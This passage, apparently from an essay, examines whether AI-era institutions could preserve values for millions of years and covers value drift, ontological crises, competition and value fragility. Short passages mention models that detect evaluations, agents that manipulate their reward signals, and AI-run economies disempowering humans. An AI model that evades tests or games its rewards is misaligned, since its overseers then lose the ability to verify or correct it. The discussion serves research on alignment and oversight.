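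All these safeguards depend on tests that reveal a system's values. Finnveden and colleagues hope that developers will be able to read an AI's thoughts and treat any doubts about the institution's principles as a warning. Current tests are much less reliable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, as one of its limitations, that models may detect tests more often than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

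### An AGI that enforces a constitution

MacAskill's Forethought essay outlines a simpler version. A dominant power that wants to keep a constitution indefinitely trains an AGI to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it. The AGI might then run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution, prevent anyone from building robots that don't, and consult the AGI when the text is unclear. The power stores copies of the AGI in several places and restarts the original to check whether versions that have kept learning still have the same goal.

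If the community wrote its rule into such a constitution, police robots would not return a runaway slave, even if the government of the day ordered them to. Unlike most constitutions, this one would not depend on officials choosing to obey it.

MacAskill thinks two countries could use the same method to make a treaty that binds them indefinitely. Each would have to verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require a way to read an AGI's goals from the numbers that make up its network. A community that doesn't control the world could then hold its neighbours to a rule they had agreed to once.

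Even a constitution that nobody can break may become ambiguous, though, when the world changes.

### When old concepts no longer fit

Suppose the founders wrote their rule before anyone could make a whole-brain emulation, and assumed that a person has one body and one life. An emulation can run in a hundred copies or sit in storage for a century, and whoever owns its computer can switch it off. The judge has to decide whether an emulation is "someone", and whether owning its computer amounts to owning it.

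This is an example of an ontological crisis, a term from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If the agent adopts a better model that lacks the things its goal refers to, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and the agent's new model may not mention them at all.

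The agent could try to translate its goal. Suppose *U*(*r*) is the value of a state *r* in the old model, and φ(*r* | *s*) is the probability that a state *s* in the new model corresponds to *r*. The value of *s* is then

*U*′(*s*) = Σ φ(*r* | *s*) · *U*(*r*)

where the sum runs over all the old states. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation in the opposite direction. He adjusts the two together until each model can stand in for the other as closely as possible, in predicting both what the agent will observe and what its actions will do.

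He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five positions. The program matched the old ends to the new ends, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But it matched the new middle position to the old second and third positions with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, it would now value the new second position at 1 and the middle one at about 0.5, although its original goal did not allow for partial success.

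Emulations raise the same difficulty. A running emulation that talks, makes plans and objects to being sold behaves much like a person, so a translation based on behaviour would probably count it as one. The translation might count a stored emulation as property, because it behaves like any other file. The founders could have disagreed if they cared about what a mind feels or might go on to do.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor example, the search gave different answers from different starting points, and he reported the best of ten attempts.

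De Blanc rejects one way to avoid the crisis, which is to define the agent's goal only in terms of its own inputs, such as a reward signal. These inputs stay the same when the agent's model changes, but they are only a stand-in for what the designers want, and the agent may manipulate them. For example, a judge whose goal was to see no reports of slavery could stop reading reports.

Banning new technology wouldn't prevent every ontological crisis. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, argues that rigorous armchair philosophy could cause severe ones by itself. He quotes the writer Wei Dai, who thinks that losing faith in God is at most a mild crisis, because the person still believes in other people and ordinary matter. Switching to a model that contains only microscopic particles is a much bigger change. A judge that adopted such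 a model might conclude that there are no persons, and therefore that the rule forbids nothing.

Byrnes also describes a dilemma for an AI that learns what is good and bad from labelled examples. If it keeps learning from new labels, new technology will eventually lead to situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If it stops, its old lessons lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes. The stored judge is an extreme case of stopping. Byrnes leans towards continued learning, partly because human societies already live this way, and he expects an AI to use foresight to protect the values that matter to it.

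### Telling drift from learning

When an informed judge reaches a conclusion that the founders never considered, the institution has to decide whether its values have drifted or it has simply learned something. Finnveden and colleagues suggest three signs of drift:

- **Contradiction.** The original judge stated its values so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the informed judge's wishes contradict them.
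- **Rejection of a summary.** A less-informed copy hears a short but faithful account of what the informed judge wants, or of how it reasoned. The copy is confident that the informed judge has departed from a rule that it never wanted broken.
- **Dependence on irrelevant details.** Informed copies reach different verdicts because they heard the arguments in a different order, or because of something else that they themselves think shouldn't matter.

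Checking for contradictions would catch a judge that wanted to let creditors own debtors. But it can't determine whether an emulation is someone, because the founders left no clear statement about that. It can also raise false alarms. Suppose the founders wrote that all machines belong to the community. Freeing an emulation might contradict that, yet the founders could well have approved after talking to one for an hour.

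The institution could apply the summary test by having a limited AI search for accurate summaries that would make the original judge object. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a good decision can easily sound terrible if the summary leaves out something crucial. For example, "The court let a man delete a copy of himself" sounds like permission to murder, but the judge might think differently if it knew that the copy had run for a minute and that the man had merged its memories with his own.

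Bad decisions can also sound harmless when their descriptions omit key facts. "The court upheld a contract that an emulation freely signed" leaves out that the emulation's makers designed it to sign. The institution can add the missing facts, but each addition makes the less-informed judge more like the informed one, until both have heard the same persuasive argument and may make the same mistake.

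Finnveden and colleagues suggest a strict definition of a faithful summary, or a very high bar for deciding that the informed judge must be wrong. A high bar lets more drift through. Suppose that one change of view in 1,000 is drift, and that a test catches 90% of drift but also rejects 5% of sound changes. About 98% of its alarms would be false. If the institution raised the bar so that the test rejected only 0.1% of sound changes but caught only half of the drift, two-thirds of the alarms would still be false.

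The order of the briefing might matter a great deal in the emulation case. Suppose one copy of the judge talks to an emulation that begs not to be sold and then reads how engineers built it, while another copy reads about the engineering first. If the first copy decides that the emulation is someone and the second decides that it isn't, the institution knows it has a problem but not which copy is right, and the founders' values may not contain an answer.

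Agreement between copies doesn't prove they are right, because one persuasive argument could change them all in the same way. The test also relies on the copies' opinion of what shouldn't influence them, and a copy that has drifted may defend the influence that changed it.

If the copies can't resolve their disagreement, Finnveden and colleagues suggest choosing an option that is definitely not catastrophic, even if it isn't the best. For example, the community could treat every running emulation as a person for the time being. If the emulations aren't people, the community loses some useful machines, but if they are people and it treats them as machines, it is enslaving them.

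### What caution costs

A more fearful institution could avoid hard questions. It could use weak AIs to recognise any argument that had caused trouble and keep it from reaching the institution's judges. It could also stop its own philosophical research and, if it had enough power, everyone else's. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, even incoherent values might last if nobody made the philosophical progress that would expose them. They think purely technological progress is unlikely to cause drift, but an institution that couldn't tolerate any unfamiliar dilemma could halt technological progress too, along with all other social change.

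Finnveden and colleagues think an institution probably wouldn't need to ban ideas, because its AI systems could stay loyal whatever they or anyone else heard. If they couldn't, the institution would have to prevent people from inventing or spreading ideas that threatened this loyalty, which might require close surveillance of the whole population. It might also have to ban better AI if its own systems were stable but less capable.

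Another option is to make minds immune to arguments. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, and that a religious zealot might choose to be so certain that no evidence could change their mind. This would protect values against good arguments as well as bad ones.

Banning philosophy while keeping technology would also be difficult. Engineers who build emulations have to decide whether deleting a test version kills someone. If the community forbids that question, it has to either forbid the engineering too or let the engineers act without thinking about it. A weak AI used as a filter can recognise arguments that have caused trouble before but may miss a new one.

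Stability is worth little if the only feasible way to achieve it destroys most of what the founders valued. Suppose that a world without philosophy or new technology has a 99% chance of keeping its values for a million years, but achieves only 1% of the good that the founders hoped for. An open world achieves all of that good if its values last, and none if they drift. The open world is the better bet as long as its values have at least a 1% chance of lasting. Founders who cared only that no one is owned might still choose to ban philosophy and new technology, or might even prefer an empty world, since no one could be owned there.

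Finnveden and colleagues argue only that stability is feasible, and they hope that few institutions would refuse to do philosophy. They add that institutions that keep investigating might all reach similar values, wherever they began. In that case, only institutions that refused to investigate could preserve a wide variety of values. A complete halt to progress also limits how long an institution can last, because the institution might not develop the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

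### Minds that the institution resets

Keeping an institution stable in this way might also harm its AI workers. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that resetting human minds often, or putting them through some of these tests, would be seriously wrong, and that AI systems may matter morally too. They don't settle whether it would be wrong to treat AIs this way. What harms a human may not harm a very different mind, and designers may be able to build AIs that can be reset without harm. Finnveden and colleagues also consider what unscrupulous people could do, and moral objections wouldn't stop such people.

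The community can't easily set aside the question of whether its workers are conscious. If they are, it creates them for its own purposes, erases their memories every month, and shuts down its judges after each verdict, which looks a lot like ownership. A freshly started judge could reasonably decide that it should free the institution's own staff first. The founders could use only AIs they were sure weren't conscious, if anyone can be sure of that, or they could give up resets and accept more drift.

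The same technique could control whole societies. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, the writer Holden Karnofsky imagines virtual environments that contain digital people and reset whenever something important changes. He finds this possibility scary.

### Doubts about the premises

If an AI's values were stored in a separate module, like a file that the rest of the program could read but not alter, the institution could protect the file with error correction and let the AI learn freely. It would then not need most of its judges and supervisors. Hanson writes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that there are many good reasons to doubt this "value modularity".

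His doubt doesn't rule out the institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe, because they designed it for AIs whose values aren't stored separately. Even a perfectly separate file of values wouldn't prevent all drift. The file might contain the sentence "no one may be owned", but the sentence's meaning would depend on the AI's concept of a person, which lies outside the file and can change as the AI learns.

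A greater threat to the stored judge is that software, as Hanson remarks, "consistently rots." Programmers say that a program rots when it stops working because the systems around it have changed, even though nobody has altered the program itself. The community could preserve the judge's whole computing environment, or simulate the old machine on new ones, but it couldn't preserve the world that the judge's concepts describe. The briefing would therefore get longer every century. After 10,000 years the judge might have to learn more than it knew when the founders stored it, and it would then hardly be an unchanged record of their values.

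Karnofsky says lock-in is one of the weakest points in his argument that this could be the most important century in history. Like Finnveden and colleagues, he thinks technology could remove most of the past causes of change, but he expects competition between societies to be harder to remove. He still takes lock-in seriously, but says he is "far from confident in the thinking here".

Finnveden and colleagues think their arguments about storing values and defending a dominant institution are solid. They are less certain that people can align AI and prevent drift, but they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they have no proof that rules out every source of drift.

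Their estimate of at least a 20% chance that a trillion-year stable society is feasible is a judgement, not a calculation, and it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to build one.

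## Whether competition would replace preserved values

Copies, proofs, judges and supervisors protect values inside a mind or an institution. Even if they work perfectly, they can't prevent influence drift, in which the values that guide the world change because the holders of some values grow faster than the holders of others.

### A small cost repeated for a long time

Suppose the community that lives by "no one may be owned" starts with 99% of the world's resources, and a rival group that owns digital minds has 1%. Neither group's values ever drift. But the community pays for its judges and supervisors, and so its economy grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than its rival's. After *t* years, the ratio of the community's resources to the rival's is

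99 · e^(−0.001*t*)

The ratio reaches 1 when *t* is ln(99)/0.001, or about 4,600 years. After 9,200 years the rival has 99%. To stay ahead for a million years, the community would have to keep the difference in growth below about 0.00046 percentage points a year.

A one-time loss of resources is much less dangerous to the community. If it spent a tenth of its resources on fortifications, its lead would fall from 99:1 to about 89:1 and then stay there. The lead disappears only if the community gives up some growth every year.

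Growth also has to continue long enough for selection to replace the community's values. An economy growing by 2% a year would multiply by about 10^39 in 4,600 years, which is probably more than the available matter and energy could support. If all growth stopped after 1,000 years, the community would still hold 97% of the resources, and its rival could gain more only by taking them from the community.

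### The selection argument

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to digital minds in the far future. They could copy and modify themselves, so their designs and values would vary, and some would put more of their resources into growth than others. If nobody limited competition, those most devoted to growth would end up with most of the resources. Minds that valued play, art or friendship for their own sake would lose ground unless these things also helped them compete. In Bostrom's most extreme case, minds hand over one mental function after another to more efficient programs, until the economy is busy but contains no conscious beings.

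Hanson made a similar argument about space in 1998. As Assadi describes it in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, settlers who use some of a star's resources for anything except reproducing and claiming more space gradually lose out to those who don't. Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

His historical example is the rise of farming. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory, even though early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased. In a forum post, bgarfinkel uses the same example to argue that as long as competition or random drift is strong, no generation really chooses the future. His intuitive judgement is that the average societies of 10,000 BC and 1000 AD would have differed less than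 half as much without technological and economic change. That would mean most of the change came from new circumstances, and values changed in response.

Modern societies do many things that don't seem to help them compete. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom might not last. People today live far above subsistence, but if wealth stops growing and population doesn't, they will have less to spare for anything but survival. And technology currently changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage.

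However, selection removes only values that put their holders at a disadvantage. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, questions the assumption that fierce competition among AIs would destroy all human values. In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that even minds that care only about expansion need great intelligence to build spaceships, so intelligence would survive. If any intelligent mind that can model itself is conscious, consciousness would survive too. Cooperation might also survive because it is useful, but Carlsmith sees less reason to expect kindness towards the weak, who have little to offer in return.

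Competition could undermine the community's rule against owning minds unless free minds always work better than owned ones. Unlike human slaves, digital minds designed to enjoy being property might have no reason to resist or escape, which could give their owners the advantage.

### Copying the winners

One reply to the selection argument is that if ruthless saving wins, patient agents can save ruthlessly too, then use what they saved for their own values once the competition is over. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. For example, an agent that wants as much happiness as possible and one that wants as many paper clips as possible can gather resources in the same way until the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paper clips. Values that differ only in how their holders eventually use resources should therefore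 be equally competitive.

Some values restrict how their holders may compete, though. If the rival's advantage comes from owning minds, the community can't copy it, even temporarily, without breaking its own rule. The community may also have to protect people its rival would abandon. It also needs the competition to end eventually. It falls behind if it starts spending on what it values while its rival still invests everything, but if it always waits, it never gets what it was saving for.

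The reply also assumes that an agent can control its successors quickly and reliably. Suppose both groups take ten years to design each new generation of AI, and the community spends another year checking that the new generation shares its values. If each design builds on the last and growth depends on these designs, the community advances at ten-elevenths of its rival's speed. If the rival grows by 2% a year, the community grows by about 1.8%, and its lead of 99 to 1 disappears in about 2,500 years. If the community could check one generation while designing the next, its designs would stay a year behind its rival's, but it would grow at the same rate and keep its lead.

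A group that doesn't check its successors also takes a risk, because they may abandon the habits that made it successful. Selection could therefore favour some checking, though not necessarily as much as a million years of stability would require. The rival may lose its own values through carelessness, but that doesn't help the community much, because whatever values replace them will still have overtaken the community's.

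Carlsmith's hardest case is a locust-like mind that wants only to grow and consume. It might burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A ship would cross 100 million light years about 1.1 million years sooner at 90.9% of the speed of light than at 90%. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something, even for paper clips, would find this strategy too wasteful to copy.

Better bargaining doesn't solve this problem, although it can solve many others. Two countries in an arms race would both prefer to spend less on weapons, so each gains from an agreement if it can trust the other to keep it. A locust gains nothing by agreeing to slow down, because it wants to consume resources as fast as possible. Nobody knows whether such minds would ever become common, or whether wasting a galaxy would make anyone faster.

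### Who owns the machines

Christiano (2014), in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, asked whether AI might make the distribution of influence permanent. He starts with a deliberately simple model in which people use today's resources to produce tomorrow's, and whoever controls today's resources also controls what they produce. Patient people invest everything, impatient people gradually lose their share, and after that the shares stay the same.

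The model fails today because the most important resource is people, whom nobody can fully own or shape. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's income, since most income goes to workers as wages. Governments may tax or confiscate the fortune. Its owner will eventually die, and the managers who take over won't have quite the same values. And if 1% of this generation shares those values, 1% of the next generation may not.

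Machine labour could change all of this. If machines did all the work, someone who owned 1% of them would receive 1% of the income from labour as well. Owners could choose the values of new machines, and appoint as manager a machine that had exactly their own values and never died. Machines might also gain political representation, which would give a set of values held by 1% of them some protection against redistribution.

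Christiano argues that luck does not upset this, because any windfall one owner loses must go to someone else unless it is destroyed. Owners can invest in looking for windfalls as they invest in anything else, so on average they should win back what they lose. He called the whole argument plausible but very far from certain.

Tomasik objects that investors make different bets. Some buy shares in Google and others in Pets.com, which failed. Index funds spread the risk, but they can't easily cover very young companies or advantages such as having gone to college with a future president. Christiano concedes that his argument shows only that shares are constant in expectation, meaning averaged over all possible outcomes.

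A group's share of the world's resources can fall to zero even if its expected share stays constant. Suppose 100 groups start with 1% each. From time to time, two of them stake everything they have on a contest, and each group's chance of winning is proportional to what it stakes. No contest changes either group's expected share, but after 99 contests one group owns everything. If the community were one of these groups, it would have a 1% chance of running the whole world by its rule, instead of being sure of 1% of the world.

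Political upheavals cause larger losses, and Tomasik points out that they have hit most institutions, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. In reply to a similar objection, Christiano argued that destroying half of all capital owners at random wouldn't change anyone's expected share. But wars don't strike at random, because people with similar values tend to live near each other, and Germany lost so much in the Second World War partly because of what its government valued.

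Coalitions are a more serious problem for the model, because they can change even the expected shares. When one power is becoming dominant, other countries may respond by uniting against it or by joining it. Christiano accepts that his model would break down if everyone else made a coordinated effort to stamp out one set of values. A community that forbids ownership of minds might well provoke such an effort from everyone who profits from owning them.

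### Losing influence without a takeover

Christiano's model assumes that owners continue to decide what their property is for. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt this. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government even if every AI followed its instructions and none seized power. Institutions now serve people partly because they need people to function, and AI could end that dependence.

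Firms that keep strict human oversight may lose business to firms that let AI make faster decisions, so competition pushes all firms to delegate. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and most would lose their main source of spending power if AI replaced them. Companies would then have less reason to produce what people want. In the worst case, AI-run businesses could outbid people for land and energy until many couldn't afford necessities.

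A growing economy could hide this shift. Suppose people direct 99% of all spending and AI systems 1%, and that human spending grows by 2% a year while AI spending grows by 10%. After 61 years, people direct only half of all spending, although they spend more than three times as much as at the start.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices, which gives citizens some power over them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by taxes on AI profits to today's oil states, which often answer less to their citizens because they don't depend on citizens' taxes.

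Humans could also lose influence over culture. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities. But if AIs create and spread ideas among themselves, an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed people.

People also can't rely on one of these systems to correct another. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax the profits and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough.

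The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, so it shows how people could lose influence but not how likely they are to lose it. The comparison with oil states also has exceptions. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, which suggests that institutions built while governments still need their citizens can outlast that need. Such institutions might not last as well if AI replaced officials, soldiers and judges at the same time.

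### What could end selection

Assadi names three conditions under which people might avoid an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. He finds it difficult to see how they could avoid one if all three were missing. If there is a 50% chance that no world government forms, a 60% chance that coordination then fails too, and a 50% chance that defenders also lack a strong advantage, the chance that all three are missing is 15%. To get it below 1%, someone would have to be nearly 80% confident that each condition would hold, even if the earlier ones had failed. The true risk could be higher, since a world government might form and then decide not to limit competition.

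MacAskill's Forethought essay gives a reason to expect a dominant institution. If AI speeds up its own development, a country or alliance with a small lead could soon have a decisive one. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar jump today could take China or the United States from about 15% to 95%. But several countries might speed up at nearly the same time, and no single state has ever ruled the world.

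Even a world government wouldn't end all selection, because the ministries, companies and AI systems within it that were best at winning budgets would gain influence. Whether the government could control this depends on its internal design. Assadi adds that a government that lasted a million years and then broke up would have existed for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth can support life.

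Separate powers can sometimes agree to limit competition without a common ruler. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best places. They enforced these rules themselves. Countries have also cooperated to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sovereign states find it harder to bind themselves to agreements about their own power, because no court can make them comply. Verifiable treaties that AI systems enforce might remove this obstacle, but not for a power that prefers unlimited competition.

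If a small group can defend its territory against a much larger one, it can survive without growing quickly. Assadi points to North Korea, whose economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's but which has far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence because of its nuclear weapons and artillery. MacAskill accepts that defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, have always been temporary. He suggests that they could become permanent once technology stops advancing, especially between stars.

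Groups would then keep whatever star systems they first claimed, unless they traded them or gave them away. MacAskill estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output. Groups could therefore divide up space soon after advanced AI arrives. The community might preserve its rule in its own systems, but it couldn't free anyone elsewhere.

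A defensive advantage would end the struggle over settled space, but it could make the race for unclaimed space fiercer, because whoever arrived first would keep it forever. A reader of Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and estimates that leaving locusts alone would reduce the future's value by perhaps 20%. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about how wars in space would go, since none has ever been fought.

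Technological maturity, the point at which no important inventions remain, would remove one cause of past instability. But Assadi's point about the speed of change is a reason to expect less stability, because once technology stops changing, selection has unlimited time to favour whatever works best with it. Maturity would preserve the community's values only if something else, such as defence or a dominant institution, stopped competitors from displacing the community. Otherwise, it would make the winners of the competition permanent.

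Aliens may set an outer limit on all of these. Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, says that a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would still meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Selection could then begin again between civilisations with no prior agreement. The estimate comes from a model rather than from observations of aliens. Even if it is right, a billion years is a thousand times as long as the million years the community wants, and its values might also survive the meeting if defence has the advantage.

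### The danger of a power that can stop competition

Hanson's stronger objection concerns what people might do to prevent selection. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* proposes a "long reflection", in which the world stays safe while people work out, for centuries if necessary, what a good society would be. It also suggests that international rules could stop any one country from becoming too populous. MacAskill recognises the paradox that the world may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in.

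Hanson replies that any power strong enough to enforce such a pause, or to limit competition between nations, could also fix its own values for good. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but guesses that central bodies with the power to regulate competition would make them converge much faster. He suspects that many people favour such bodies because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He does not accuse MacAskill of this, but says that MacAskill overlooks the danger in his own proposals.

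In his later essay, MacAskill warns that concentrated power is dangerous because people who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and because a dictator never has to listen to opposing arguments. Carlsmith adds the risk of stagnation, since a power that suppresses every possible competitor also suppresses experiment and growth. He compares such a power to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

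The community's choice depends on how badly it would do without such a power. If it grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than its competitors for 10,000 years, its share falls from 99% to less than half of 1%. A 20% chance that a world government would permanently enforce the community's rule might then look attractive. But the other 80% could include a government that made the ownership of minds permanent, whereas under competition the owners might also lose power eventually. If defence had the advantage over attack, the community could keep its territory without taking either risk.

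Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable limits on competition, at least against locusts, despite the dangers of imposing them. A ban on locusts alone would need less power than general control over what people value. But minds can become more like locusts by degrees. Someone who starts to want money or influence for its own sake may gain a small advantage over someone who wants it only as a means, and an enforcer would have to decide how much of this to allow. bgarfinkel notes that giving one generation control over the future is an improvement only if its choices would lead to better outcomes than competition would.

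## Which changes in values should be prevented

A generation with the power to stop competition would still have to decide what to hold fixed. If it prevented every change in values, it would also prevent the changes it would have welcomed.

### Content, procedure or limits

The founders of the community could fix the content of their values, so that a rule such as "no one may be owned" holds for a million years exactly as they understood it. They could instead fix only a procedure, such as a vote after open debate, and accept whatever values it produces. Or they could fix a few limits and leave everything else to their descendants.

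Fixed content gives the surest protection against people who want to own others, but it makes the founders' mistakes permanent. If the founders thought only humans count as "someone", the machines that enforce the rule will never protect an emulation. Explicit wording can also narrow what people notice. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value collapse" for cases where a simple measure crowds out a richer value, as when students care about grades and lose interest in wisdom. A community that only counted ownership contracts might overlook a lender whose debtors can never leave.

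A fixed procedure lets descendants correct such mistakes but also make new ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance per century that a vote repeals the rule against owning people, and once it is repealed, a 20% chance per century that a vote restores it. Over a million years, owning people would be legal for about 48,000 years on average, even though the procedure never failed. If owned people lost the vote, and this cut the chance of restoring the rule to 0.1% per century, the rule would be in force only about 10% of the time.

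That is a reason to treat the rule as a limit on the procedure, since a vote means little if the winners can enslave the losers. The founders might add a right to leave and a ban on destroying anyone's ability to change their mind. Within these limits, their descendants could worship, trade and organise their families as they pleased. But the limits themselves fix some values, and someone has to interpret them. A short list may also omit something the founders cared about, and how much that matters depends on how much of a good future would be lost if one value were missing.

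### Is value fragile?

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) argues that the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherited human morals in detail. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but no sense of boredom, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it has. A mind that put no value on experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks the loss of a single value could ruin the future in more than one case, though not in every case. The missing value wouldn't return by itself, because nobody would be left who wanted it back.

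He hopes for strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine rather than descendants who resemble him, but he thinks they will exist only if someone who values such a world works to create it. A change can be an improvement only by some standard, and he thinks that standard exists only in human brains.

Whether he is right depends partly on how the parts of a good future combine. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers value as a product of factors, so the total is zero if any factor is zero. Suppose a good future has 20 components, and each has a 0.1% chance per century of disappearing for good. After 10,000 years, 90% of the components remain on average. If their values add up, the future has lost about a tenth of its value. If they multiply, there is an 86% chance that it has lost all of it.

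People who think human value is robust expect something closer to the sum, or expect many kinds of mind to have what matters. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, thinks that joy and happiness are probably common among minds. He also thinks that a mind's training probably reveals something about what it will want later, and that people can probably influence it after the start, since they may have a long time to reward good behaviour. Yudkowsky himself thinks evolved aliens would probably have something like pleasure and pain, though he is less sure about boredom and doubts they would have a sense of humour.

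Carlsmith gives the best general argument for fragility he knows, though he doesn't consider it airtight. Two slightly different goals may recommend the same actions in ordinary life. But a very powerful agent searches a much larger range of possibilities, and the best outcome by one goal may be no better than a random outcome by the other. For example, an AI that tried to end slavery but took "owned" to mean "subject to a legal title" would free every ordinary slave. But if it redesigned the whole economy to minimise legal titles, it might create a world where a few people controlled everyone else through debt.

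According to this argument, a small error is dangerous mainly when one agent pushes its goal to an extreme. The argument gives less reason to worry about an AI that has a slightly wrong idea of honesty but works among many others and can't remake the world.

### Human descendants and AIs

Hanson's essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that an AI's makers can learn little from training it about what it will want once it is powerful, and that few of the things it might want include happy people. Hanson replies that the same argument would count against any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones. Some people objected that AIs will change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He answers that human culture also changes quickly and makes people very pliable.

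Carlsmith accepts that the charge is uncomfortable, but he thinks that if future humans would drift until their world was worthless by present standards, people who care about the future have a reason to steer it more. This need not mean making today's opinions permanent. Hanson reminds his readers that they are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make everyone more Greek. Carlsmith calls this a poor test, since beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. He asks instead whether the Greeks would be glad if they understood. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would change his mind after hearing the arguments against it. If so, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

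This answer doesn't help with changes that reason didn't cause, and Hanson thinks most changes are of that kind. If the Greeks would still be horrified after full reflection, then the change was a loss by their standards. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be, but neither can test this by asking them.

Hanson's charge is stronger against the extreme version of fragility. Carlsmith points out that some of his own friends would accept endless repetition of bliss, or life in a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, they would destroy the future if they controlled it. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each ruin the world by the other's standards. Even a single person might change a little after reading a book or falling in love, and then no longer be fit to control the future by their earlier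 standards.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He notes that people with different values already live together, partly because nobody has the power to impose one set on everyone. Part of the problem is then keeping power balanced, though people with good values still need enough power to protect themselves. A reader of his essay points out that every birth adds someone with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people think population growth is bad for that reason. If power stays divided, the founders don't have to specify a good future exactly, and a few limits may be enough.

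### Lewis and the conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man*, as Carlsmith describes it, C. S. Lewis worries about a generation that masters heredity and education so completely that it can choose the values of everyone after it. He calls the few who make the choice "conditioners". Lewis compares earlier teachers, who passed on a morality they believed bound them too, to old birds teaching young ones to fly. Conditioners who believed in no objective morality would treat people as a farmer treats poultry, and Lewis concludes that later generations would be their slaves.

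Carlsmith replies that Lewis confuses choosing who will exist with changing someone who already does. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who wants only paper clips, and someone diverts it to a button that creates Bob, who loves joy. Nobody has brainwashed Alice, because she never existed, and Bob is glad to be alive. Bob is also as free as anyone else. His maker could predict that he would choose joy, but he still chooses it himself, for his own reasons.

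The community can't rely on this distinction alone. Someone who creates a digital mind that enjoys being property hasn't brainwashed anyone either. Carlsmith adds that makers may owe the minds they create certain rights and resources, even if those minds are happy to exist. The founders could object on that ground. The distinction also doesn't excuse current methods of training AI, which repeatedly adjust a system that already exists. If such a system matters morally and has come to want something, further training might resemble brainwashing.

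Carlsmith thinks that when someone tries to change the values of people who already exist, it matters whether those people consent, whether they understand what they are agreeing to, and how the influence works. He would let someone try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons. He makes an exception for defence, and would fire a dart that made a Nazi permanently kind if that were the only way to stop the Nazi from killing five children. But only the attempted murder justifies the dart, so it would be wrong to use it on a peaceful neighbour who collects paper clips.

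Carlsmith also argues that refusing to influence the future isn't neutral, because it leaves the future to natural selection, chance and whoever else is willing to act. Still, he wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes any choice it can't undo.

### What makes a change legitimate

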